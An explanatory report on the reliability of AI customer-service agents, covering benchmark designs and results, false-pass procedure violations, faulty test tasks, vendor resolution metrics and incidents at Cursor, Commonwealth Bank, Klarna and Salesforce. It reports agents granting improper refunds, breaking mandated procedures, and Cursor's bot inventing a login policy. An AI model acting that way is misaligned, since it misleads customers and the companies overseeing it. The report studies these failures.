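Gartner found that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service interaction. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences, but part of it must be because some of the companies didn't offer a chatbot.

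Gartner (2026) found that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT for a service problem as to use a company's own chatbot, which would put the share using outside tools at roughly 20%. This also complicates the Qualtrics result, because some people who said they had used AI for customer service may have been thinking of ChatGPT. Their disappointment would then not be evidence about a company's own agent.

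## Controlled tests of customer-service agents

Unlike surveys, controlled tests can measure how often agents make mistakes. In these tests, an agent serves simulated customers, and the researchers know the correct outcome in advance. In tests from late 2026, the best models completed about 60% to 85% of tasks. They did worse when they had to succeed at the same task several times, and in one test, agents broke a required procedure in most of the runs where they reached the correct result. Researchers chose the tasks, so these scores don't measure how often live agents fail.

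### How a test works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench* (also written "tau-bench"), introduced a design that several later tests share. They worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and built an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. The airline has four parts:

- A database of invented records, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
- Thirteen tools that the agent can use, six of which change the records.
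- A written company policy, which the agent receives at the start.
- A simulated customer, played by a second language model with private instructions about who it is and what it wants.

The agent and the simulated customer exchange messages until the customer has nothing more to ask. Software then compares the final database with the correct version. The agent passes if the two match and its messages included every fact the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. It can phrase its replies in any way and look up records in any order.

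This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the agent would fail one of those runs even if it did what the customer asked. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity.

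### Changing a basic economy flight

In one airline task, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to change the flight. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the reservation and book a new one. A successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The agent asks for the customer's ID and reservation number, and uses a tool to fetch the reservation.
2. It sees that the ticket is basic economy, explains that the flight can't change, and suggests cancelling and rebooking.
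3. It checks that the policy allows the cancellation, for instance because the customer booked less than 24 hours ago.
4. It searches for new flights, lists the details and the payment method, and waits for the customer to say yes.
5. It cancels the old reservation with one tool and makes the new booking with another.
6. The software checks that the database contains the cancelled reservation and the correct new one.

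The tool for changing flights doesn't enforce the policy, so an agent that overlooks the rule can change the flight and leave the customer happy. The agent still fails the test because the database shows a changed reservation.

An agent would pass the test even if it cancelled and rebooked without the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of an agent that processes a return the customer hasn't confirmed.

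### Measuring repeated success with pass^k

One successful run shows that an agent can complete a task, but a company needs it to do so for every customer with the same request. Results vary because the language model may respond differently each time and customers may word the request differently.

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

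C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and *k* is 2. There are ten possible pairs of runs, and six of them contain two successes, so the estimate is 0.6.

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits code because a programmer can discard failed attempts. A customer usually gets only one attempt, so pass^k is more relevant to customer service.

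An agent with a high success rate per run can still have a low pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k runs of a task. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

The same formula can't convert an average over different tasks into pass^k. Suppose an agent averages 90% across ten tasks. If its success rate is 90% on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If it always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the company can send the tenth type of request to an employee. The formula also assumes that repeated runs are independent and have a fixed success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports systematic violations of this assumption in tests of coding, web research and document processing. A company therefore needs to run each test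 several times to measure an agent's pass^k.

GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts at the same shop task less than 25% of the time (pass^8). These scores are only of historical interest, because the models are obsolete and researchers have since found faults in about half of the airline tasks.

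### Princeton's reliability tests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed a check for errors, along with a test of general assistant work such as web research. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

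They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy had risen steadily. Their overall reliability score is the average of three scores: consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, and predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

The consistency component includes outcome consistency, which for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the agent's runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half.

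Princeton publishes detailed results on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The table compares an early-2024 model with a much newer one, using the leaderboard's results for *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Result on the 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
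| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The overall score understates the progress that matters to a company. Claude 3 Haiku has the higher robustness score because robustness compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its normal accuracy, and an agent that usually fails has little accuracy to lose.

The percentages in the table fit three runs per task, not the five that the paper describes. Assuming three runs, the newer model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in every run on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks, while Claude 3 Haiku did so on at most three. Both models were unpredictable on about a quarter of the tasks, with mixed results on six for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude 3 Haiku.

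Most models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and real customers vary their wording constantly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* lists incorrect charges and refunds as the most common violation, although the newest models had far fewer violations overall.

Confidence scores can also be a poor basis for handoffs. When the researchers compared one of GPT-5.2's successes with one of its failures, the model had reported more confidence in the success only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have generally improved at distinguishing successes from failures on the airline tasks, but not on general assistant work. A company that hands off low-confidence conversations should first check that its agent reports lower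 confidence when it fails.

### Repeated success in newer tests

Two tests from the last months of 2026 include newer models and repeated runs. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks built from the procedures of a large payments company. The agent serves business customers who need, for example, to move money between currencies while keeping a minimum balance. It must find the relevant rules among 789 documents, some of them outdated, and has 601 business tools to choose from. The score, called strict success, counts only runs in which the agent reaches the customer's goal without breaking a rule.

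*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas, including retail, travel and customer support. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer-service software and agents.

| Model and test | Average success per run | Success in all three runs | Expected in all three if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, BizAgentBench | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23% |
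| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, BizAgentBench | 43.3% | 26.0% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, BizAgentBench | 43.3% | 22.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, BizAgentBench | 32.7% | 10.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, CRM-Agent-Bench | 85.5% | 78.2% | 63% |

The last column shows the average success rate cubed. Every model did better than this, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. Companies can therefore identify the difficult types of request and have employees handle them.

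Clustering doesn't remove the uncertainty, however. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 20 of the 50 tasks, which account for 60 of its 92 successful runs. The other 32 successes came from tasks it also failed at least once, with at most two successes per task, so it had mixed results on at least 16 tasks. A company that ran each of those tasks once could easily have put some of them in the wrong group.

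BizAgentBench tasks are much harder than a typical refund. The researchers' own solutions average 112 tool calls per task, while the retailer's refund agent needs only a few. Much of the difficulty is in asking customers the right questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all the customer's information at the start, its success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. Giving it the correct documents raised the rate only to 50.0%.

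### Correct outcomes and broken procedures

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often customer-service agents produce false passes, in which the agent reaches the right result but breaks procedure. The researchers tested seven models on 120 tasks, for 840 runs in total, covering banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, partly funded the study.

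Their main example is a customer who tells a bank that they did not authorise a payment. The bank in this example requires customers to confirm such reports in writing. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, it must tell the customer about that requirement and give them the address when they make the report orally. A compliant agent would handle the case as follows:

1. It finds the payment and prepares a draft dispute.
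2. It tells the customer to confirm the report in writing and gives the address.
3. It shows the customer the draft, and the customer confirms that the details are right.
4. The system files the dispute.

A second agent skips step 2 but does everything else correctly. Both agents file identical disputes, so both would pass a check of the bank's records. But the second agent's customer doesn't know that the bank expects written confirmation, and may never send it.

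In CXBench, 582 of the 840 runs (69.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8% of all runs) also followed the procedure. The other 466 (55.5% of all runs) were false-passes, which broke at least one rule but would have passed a test of outcomes alone. False-passes made up 80% of the runs that reached the right outcome.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
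| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4o mini reached the right outcome about equally often, but GPT-5.4 was eight times as likely to also follow the procedure.

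Results also varied by industry. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 6% also followed the procedure. In healthcare, 14% reached the right outcome and 2% also followed the procedure, so most failures there were wrong outcomes.

### Why false-pass rates differ so much

BizAgentBench also checks procedure, but its false-pass rates are far lower. GPT-6 Sol reached the customer's goal in 97 of 150 runs and broke a rule in five of those 97. Claude Opus 5 had no false passes in 50 runs. In four false passes by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the customer's balance fell below the required minimum and later recovered. For example, if an account holds $60 and must always keep at least $20, an agent that pays a $60 bill breaks the rule immediately, even if a refund restores the balance an hour later.

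The gap between the two tests probably comes more from their different kinds of rules than from better models. Better models can't fully explain it, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash took both tests, and false-passes made up 83% of its correct outcomes in CXBench but 27% in BizAgentBench, although the second figure comes from only 11 runs. Many of CXBench's rules require the agent to tell the customer something, and an agent can easily leave out a sentence that has no effect on the task. BizAgentBench's rules mostly concern approvals, balances and protected records. A false-pass rate from one test is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform under different rules.

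CRM-Agent-Bench separates forbidden actions from incomplete work. In 165 of its 555 tasks, the rules forbid the agent from doing something, such as changing a protected record. The 16 systems fully succeeded in 66.8% of runs on these tasks, compared with 82.1% on the rest. They took no forbidden action in 91.2% of runs on the restricted tasks, so most failures there came from not completing the permitted work correctly. Blocking dangerous tools would prevent some of the forbidden actions but wouldn't fix the incomplete work. The restricted tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so the rules didn't necessarily cause the 15-point gap.

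Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas, with an average success rate of 56%. The next hardest was travel, at 77%. Muse Glimmer 30B had the highest customer-support success rate, at 68%, but ranked twelfth overall. An overall ranking could therefore mislead a company choosing a model for customer support.

Checking that an agent followed the right procedure can't replace checking the records it changed. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, the agent gave an acceptable reply and took the required actions in the right order, but it processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

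### Faulty tasks

An agent can also fail a test without doing anything wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of τ-bench airline runs by 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key contradicted the airline's policy in nine tasks, the customer's instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading had errors in the other eight. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

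Removing the 25 faulty tasks nearly doubles the average score, mostly because almost no agent could pass them consistently. For the average over all 50 tasks to be 20.8%, the average on those 25 must have been about 1.6%.

The method could have made the corrected score too high. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults in hard tasks than in easy ones. But they checked each task by hand, and an earlier audit by other researchers identified 24 faulty tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes some of the faults, including answer keys that cancel flights the policy doesn't let agents cancel, and tasks that are impossible because they refer to past dates. The correction therefore seems broadly right, though 40.0% isn't a precise estimate of the agents' ability.

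Faults can also raise scores. Princeton removed one agent's airline results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline*. According to Future AGI, the original τ-bench tasks are still available, but their developers no longer update them and direct users to a corrected successor. A τ-bench score is hard to interpret unless its publisher says which version was used.

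### Simulated customers

Real customers may be more persistent than simulated ones. Only some τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer to keep asking for an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 such tasks and counted how often the agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo granted these requests about four times as often. If a retailer's customers learn that persistence works, the two agents could cost it very different amounts.

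Simulated customers can also miss an agent's mistakes. In one τ-bench run, the customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it matched the request. Some real customers would have noticed the mistake and given the agent a chance to correct it.

In BizAgentBench, Zhao and colleagues used four different language models to play the customer, and Qwen3.8-27B's success rate stayed between 30.7% and 36.0%. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on which model plays the customer. But all four models followed the same instructions and could share the same weaknesses, so the results don't show that any of them behaves like a real customer. Researchers could test this by having paid volunteers play the customer in the same tasks.

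### Strict graders

CXBench fails a run for breaking any one rule, however minor. Only about 20% of the runs that reached the correct outcome also passed its procedure check. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 85% of the time would meet all ten at about the same rate, so the 80% that failed could include many runs with one small omission.

The scoring rules strongly affected the pass rate in one set of GPT-5.4 runs. When the agent could submit forms itself, 0.8% of runs passed both checks. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the rules about how submission should work, 18.3% passed.

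Timing rules can also be stricter than the law they are based on. In the bank example, CXBench requires the agent to mention written confirmation before it asks the customer to approve the draft. Regulation E requires the bank to mention it when the customer gives oral notice, and Yu and colleagues chose the draft as a practical checkpoint. They state that a false-pass isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

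Mistakes by the grader are a smaller concern. A language model alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, so the results depend heavily on its accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that it agreed with a software-engineering expert on 88% of 120 runs. The published rates imply that the expert passed 27 runs and the model passed 33, so the model was slightly more lenient. However, the researchers had used these runs to develop the grader, and it could be less accurate on new ones. Replacing the model with a newer one, GPT-6 Astra, raised the overall pass rate by less than one percentage point.

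### The models tested

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Princeton (Rabanser and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (two settings), GPT-5.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash; Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 |
| Log analysis (Kirgis and colleagues) | 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| CXBench (Yu and colleagues) | GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o mini |
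| BizAgentBench (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen3.5-9B |
| CRM-Agent-Bench (Banerjee and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.1 Pro Preview; Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.6 Terra, Sol and Luna, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-4.1 Nano; Inkling Small NVFP4, Muse Glimmer 30B, Nemotron Super 3 120B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B |

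Newer models have overtaken the strongest models tested, so today's best would probably score higher on all five tests, though how much higher is unknown. The CXBench results are the most likely to be out of date, because its best-known model, GPT-5.4, is well behind the current leaders. However, many companies run older or cheaper models to save money, so the older results may still describe some live agents fairly well.

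In BizAgentBench, Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict success rate, at 64.0%, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol's 61.3% is too small to show which model is better. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 only once per task, so it is unknown how consistently it would succeed on repeated attempts.

### Test scores and live failure rates

A model that fails 39% of test tasks won't necessarily fail 39% of a retailer's customers. Test designers choose varied and difficult tasks, while many real requests are simple. Suppose an agent succeeds with 99% of order-tracking questions and 60% of disputed refunds. If nine in ten customers ask about tracking and the rest dispute refunds, its overall success rate is 95%. In a test with equal numbers of each, its success rate would be about 80%.

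Handoffs also count differently in tests than in companies. The τ-bench policy allows an agent to transfer a customer only if the request is outside the actions it can take, so an agent that hands over a difficult but permitted booking change would fail, even though an employee might then make the change. Companies can also fix the sequence of steps an agent follows or require approval for large payments, as many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did.

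Other differences could make live results worse than test scores. Real customers may be more persistent, company records may contain errors, and a policy may change without anyone updating the agent's instructions. Test scores are more useful for comparing agents under the same conditions and finding which types of task they fail. Measuring a live failure rate requires checking a random sample of real conversations. The resolution rates that companies publish don't measure it, because a resolved conversation can still contain a mistake.

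### Passing a company's tests and failing its customers

About half of the firms in VentureBeat's surveys had an agent or AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. The controlled tests suggest several reasons, one of which is that a company may run each test case only once. Suppose the retailer's refund agent correctly handles returns without a receipt 80% of the time. It has an 80% chance of passing a single test, but if 50 customers a month ask for such a return, about ten will get the wrong result.

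Five runs of the same case would still miss the problem about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Fourteen runs would miss it less than 5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. They consider this especially important for customer-service chatbots, where no employee checks the output before it takes effect.

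A company that checks only the final records, as the τ-bench software largely does, would miss the omitted notice in the bank example and most of the other violations in CXBench. Checking procedure as well takes more work, because someone has to decide which steps are mandatory and how to recognise them in a conversation.

A company's own tests may also be wrong. Researchers found faults in about half the airline tasks in a well-known public test, so test cases that a company writes quickly probably have some too. If an answer key gives the wrong returns period, engineers may adjust the agent until it gives customers the same wrong period.

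## Case reports and companies' own performance figures

Case reports show how AI agents fail with real customers, but not how often. Companies' performance figures cover millions of conversations, but most measure how many ended without an employee stepping in, including those where the customer gave up. Salesforce has reported resolution rates between 63% and 85% for its own support agent, and these figures probably don't all count the same thing.

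### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI programming assistant, began logging some customers out when they switched devices. Customers who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", who said this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was an AI system and had made the policy up. Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, had reached $100 million in annual revenue about two years after launching the product.

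Sam, Cursor's AI support agent, made its mistake in what it told a customer, so the limits PYMNTS found, which only let agents look up information, would not have prevented it. An employee who read each reply before it was sent might have caught the mistake, but Cursor used AI as the "first filter" for support emails.

The mistake came to light when a customer posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company then began labelling AI-written replies, refunded the customer and fixed the logout fault, apparently a timing error on slow connections.

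Labels give customers a reason to double-check an answer but don't make it more accurate. The logout fault was new, so Cursor's help pages presumably didn't mention it. An agent that has no accurate explanation to give should hand the customer to an employee.

Cursor has kept automating support since then. Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025) reports that Truell said in December 2025 that AI handled about 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees. Because those tickets came from employees, the figure doesn't show whether customers now get better answers.

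### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after adding an AI voice bot to its enquiries line. The bot handled simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports a claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week.

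The Finance Sector Union gave a different account in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. In Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank said it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and was reviewing its internal processes. The 45 employees could stay, move to another role or take redundancy.

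Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot keeps 2,000 calls from reaching employees in a week when demand rises by 3,000, employees still get 1,000 more calls. But the claimed reduction in calls looks too small to justify the job cuts by itself. Forty-five full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took about 50 minutes, including breaks and gaps between calls.

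None of these reports describes the bot giving a customer a wrong answer. The bank's management announced the cuts without properly testing its staffing forecast. The case is still relevant to human oversight because a handoff only works if someone is free to take the call.

### Klarna's return to human staff

The AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Leggett, an analyst, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and said the assistant couldn't deal with complicated questions. Leggett added that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge, the people best placed to take over those questions.

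In mid-2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide "VIP" service while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna also began recruiting some of its customers to work as support staff on demand. The AI assistant's workload grew over the same period, although reports often describe these changes as a reversal. According to CXM (2025), Klarna said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees by the third quarter of 2025, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million.

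The 853 figure measures volume, so it rises when the assistant handles more conversations, whether or not it handles them well. Klarna's satisfaction figures are more relevant. The company reported no drop in satisfaction after the rollout, and later said that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with employees.

That comparison could make the assistant look better than it is if it gets the easier questions. If employees satisfied 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones, they would score 80% on an even mix. An assistant that got only easy questions and also scored 80% would be "on a par", although employees would have satisfied 90% of the same customers. Klarna could check this by randomly sending some easy questions to employees and comparing the results.

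Klarna is expanding its AI's role with a personal assistant that finds products and buys them for the customer. The company opened a waiting list for the assistant in *From returns to restaurant bookings*, published in November 2026. A mistake by this assistant could directly cost a customer money, which a generic answer seldom does.

### Resolution, containment and handoff rates

The handoff rate is the share of conversations that an agent passes to an employee, and the containment rate is the share that it doesn't. The resolution rate is meant to be the share of conversations in which the agent solves the customer's problem. Companies can rarely observe whether the problem was solved, so they infer it from how the conversation ended, and their rules for doing so differ.

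Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that an answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. It normally charges the business $0.99 per resolution. If a frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges for it. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to an employee.

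Intercom can also count a conversation as resolved after the customer has asked for a person. This happens if Fin is set to collect details before the handoff and the customer stops replying. A conversation still counts as resolved if an employee steps in to correct Fin's answer, unless the customer had asked for more help. A business customer, bosbeest, objected in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that an employee would write in the same chat only to solve the problem.

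On its own help site, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff, which other companies call containment. It counts customers as having abandoned the agent only if they leave before asking a question. The rule is stricter for the agent Salesforce has sold since July 2026, because businesses pay $2 per resolution and nothing if the customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy, according to *Agentforce Help Agent*. *Agentforce Help Agent* advises buyers to get a written agreement on what counts as a resolution and who measures it.

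Zendesk, another vendor, uses a language model to verify each resolution before billing for it, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. This can catch some cases where the customer gave up, but Zendesk is then using its own software to grade work it charges for. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls this kind of arrangement an inherent conflict of interest.

An example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the retailer's refund agent has 1,000 conversations in a month:

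| What happens | Conversations | Contained | Resolved under Intercom's rule | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves the problem and the customer says so | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent solves the problem and the customer leaves without comment | 350 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent gives a wrong answer, and the customer believes it and leaves | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent gives an unhelpful answer and the customer gives up | 150 | Yes | Yes | No |
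| The agent hands over a refund above its limit | 170 | No | No | Yes |
| The agent hands over a simple request it should have handled | 80 | No | No | No |

The containment rate and the resolution rate under Intercom's rule are both 75%, but the agent solved only 55% of the problems. Customers confirmed a solution for only 20%, and even some of those solutions may be wrong, since a customer who believes a wrong answer may also thank the agent.

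The agent handed off 25% of conversations, but 170 of the 250 handoffs were correct because the retailer wants an employee to decide on large refunds. If those 170 count as successes, the agent did the right thing in 72% of conversations.

Suppose the retailer has the agent offer a transfer to an employee after any unhelpful answer, and 100 of the 150 customers who would have given up accept. Containment falls from 75% to 65%, although 100 more customers get help. A manager whose bonus depends on containment would therefore have a reason to hide the handoff button. BTW Media's *Intercom's AI support test is the resolution customers accept* similarly argues that a lower resolution rate may be healthy if the agent hands over risky cases early.

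Tracking repeat contacts would identify some of the customers who gave up. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a customer may instead phone the shop or start a new chat. Info-Tech Research Group's *Salesforce is putting deflection-era customer service on notice* recommends that businesses track repeat contact, handoff quality and the work of correcting mistakes, and compare the results with the vendor's bill.

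### Salesforce's support agent

Salesforce has one of the best-documented large deployments. Its agent answers questions about the company's products, draws on each customer's history, and can do some routine tasks or pass the conversation to a support engineer. The deployment began with a four-week pilot for 200 users. *Salesforce crosses 1 million Agentforce conversations* reports growth from 126 conversations in the initial rollout to about 32,000 a week nine months later. By May 2026 the agent had handled 4 million enquiries, twice as many as human staff (Fisher, 2026, *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*).

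Employees check the agent's performance but don't approve each answer. Stauber, who runs the team responsible, writes that staff read every transcript until there were too many. They now test the agent twice a month on several hundred invented questions based on real support requests. A language model grades the agent's first answer to each question, and employees review the answers that fail. New features must score at least as well as the existing agent before release.

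In October 2025, 60% of answers passed this test, and 76% passed a later one. An answer fails if it is irrelevant, incorrect or incomplete, so many of the failures may be minor. Employees review the failed answers, so they can find good answers that the grader wrongly rejected, but not bad ones that it wrongly accepted.

The published resolution rates are harder to interpret. All of these figures are for Salesforce's own help site:

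| When | Published resolution rate |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 84% |
| After 1 million requests | "More than 85%" and "nearly 80%", on the same page |
| June 2026 | 70% of 4.3 million enquiries |
| June 2026 | 62% |
| After 5 million conversations | More than 63% |

The first figure comes from VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*, and the second pair comes from Tableau, a Salesforce company. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* reports the 70% figure, and Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce acquires Fin (formerly Intercom), adding 30K AI customers* reports the 62% figure. The last figure comes from Salesforce.

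The company may have changed which conversations it counts between the 70% and 63% figures. If both were running totals with the same definition, the agent would have resolved only about a quarter or less of the 700,000 conversations in between, which is unlikely. The company now separately tracks customers who ask for a person immediately. If these made up 10% of conversations, leaving them out would raise 63% to 70%.

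Salesforce's UK chief executive said that the company's agent resolved 85% of conversations without human intervention and that 2% needed a person, according to ITPro's *Marc Benioff’s agentic AI gambit is paying dividends*. The other 13% are unexplained, and some of those customers may have given up.

The number of support cases is better evidence of the agent's effect, because it doesn't depend on how Salesforce classifies a conversation. In July 2025, cases had fallen by 5%, or roughly 100,000 a year, since Salesforce receives about two million support requests annually. Chief executive Marc Benioff said the agent had handled 1.5 million enquiries in nine months, HR Dive reported. At an 84% resolution rate, that is about 1.7 million resolved conversations a year, or about 17 for each support case avoided.

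Most of those customers would probably have searched the help pages if the agent hadn't existed. The agent may still have saved them time, and cases might have risen without it. But "84% resolved" doesn't mean the agent took over 84% of the support staff's work. Benioff also said Salesforce had cut its support workforce from about 9,000 to about 5,000 while satisfaction held steady. A 5% fall in cases can't explain a cut that large, so other changes, such as moving engineers to different roles, must have contributed.

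Salesforce has since become more selective about agents in its internal operations, going from hundreds to a few. Senior vice-president Andy White told Lazzaro (2026), "We chased too much all at once" (*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*).

The other widely quoted figure is Fin's average resolution rate of 76%, which Fin bases on 12,000 business customers. The rate is 58% at Anthropic and 65% to 72% at the retail-software company Lightspeed. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for new deployments and 60% to 80% for mature ones. Fin reported all of these figures itself. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September (Salesforce, 2026), so the same company now publishes both sets of figures.

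### Which failures become public

A failure becomes a case report only if a customer notices it and makes it public, and a journalist or researcher becomes interested. All three are more likely at a well-known firm. Suppose a bank's agent and a small shop's agent both fail once in 1,000 conversations. If the bank has a million conversations a year and the shop has 2,000, the bank has about 1,000 failures and the shop about two. If each failure has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming news, the chance of at least one story that year is 86% for the bank and 0.4% for the shop. The bank is about 200 times as likely to make the news, although the agents are equally reliable.

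Whether an agent's failure becomes public can depend more on the company's fame than on its size. Cursor was a young company, but its customers were programmers who read the same forums, so they could quickly compare the replies they received. A bakery customer who gets the wrong collection time from an agent is unlikely to find anyone else with the same problem. The lack of published cases from very small firms is therefore weak evidence that their agents fail less often.

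The number of articles is no better as a measure of how often agents fail. MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk* retells four incidents, including Cursor's and the one behind the Air Canada ruling, and suggests that they help explain why 74% of companies in Sinch's survey had withdrawn an agent. Four incidents at other companies can't explain why more than a thousand companies withdrew theirs. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists the Cursor failure as one incident with three reports. The failure would count as one incident whether Sam had misled five customers or 5,000, and the entry doesn't show how many emails Sam answered correctly.

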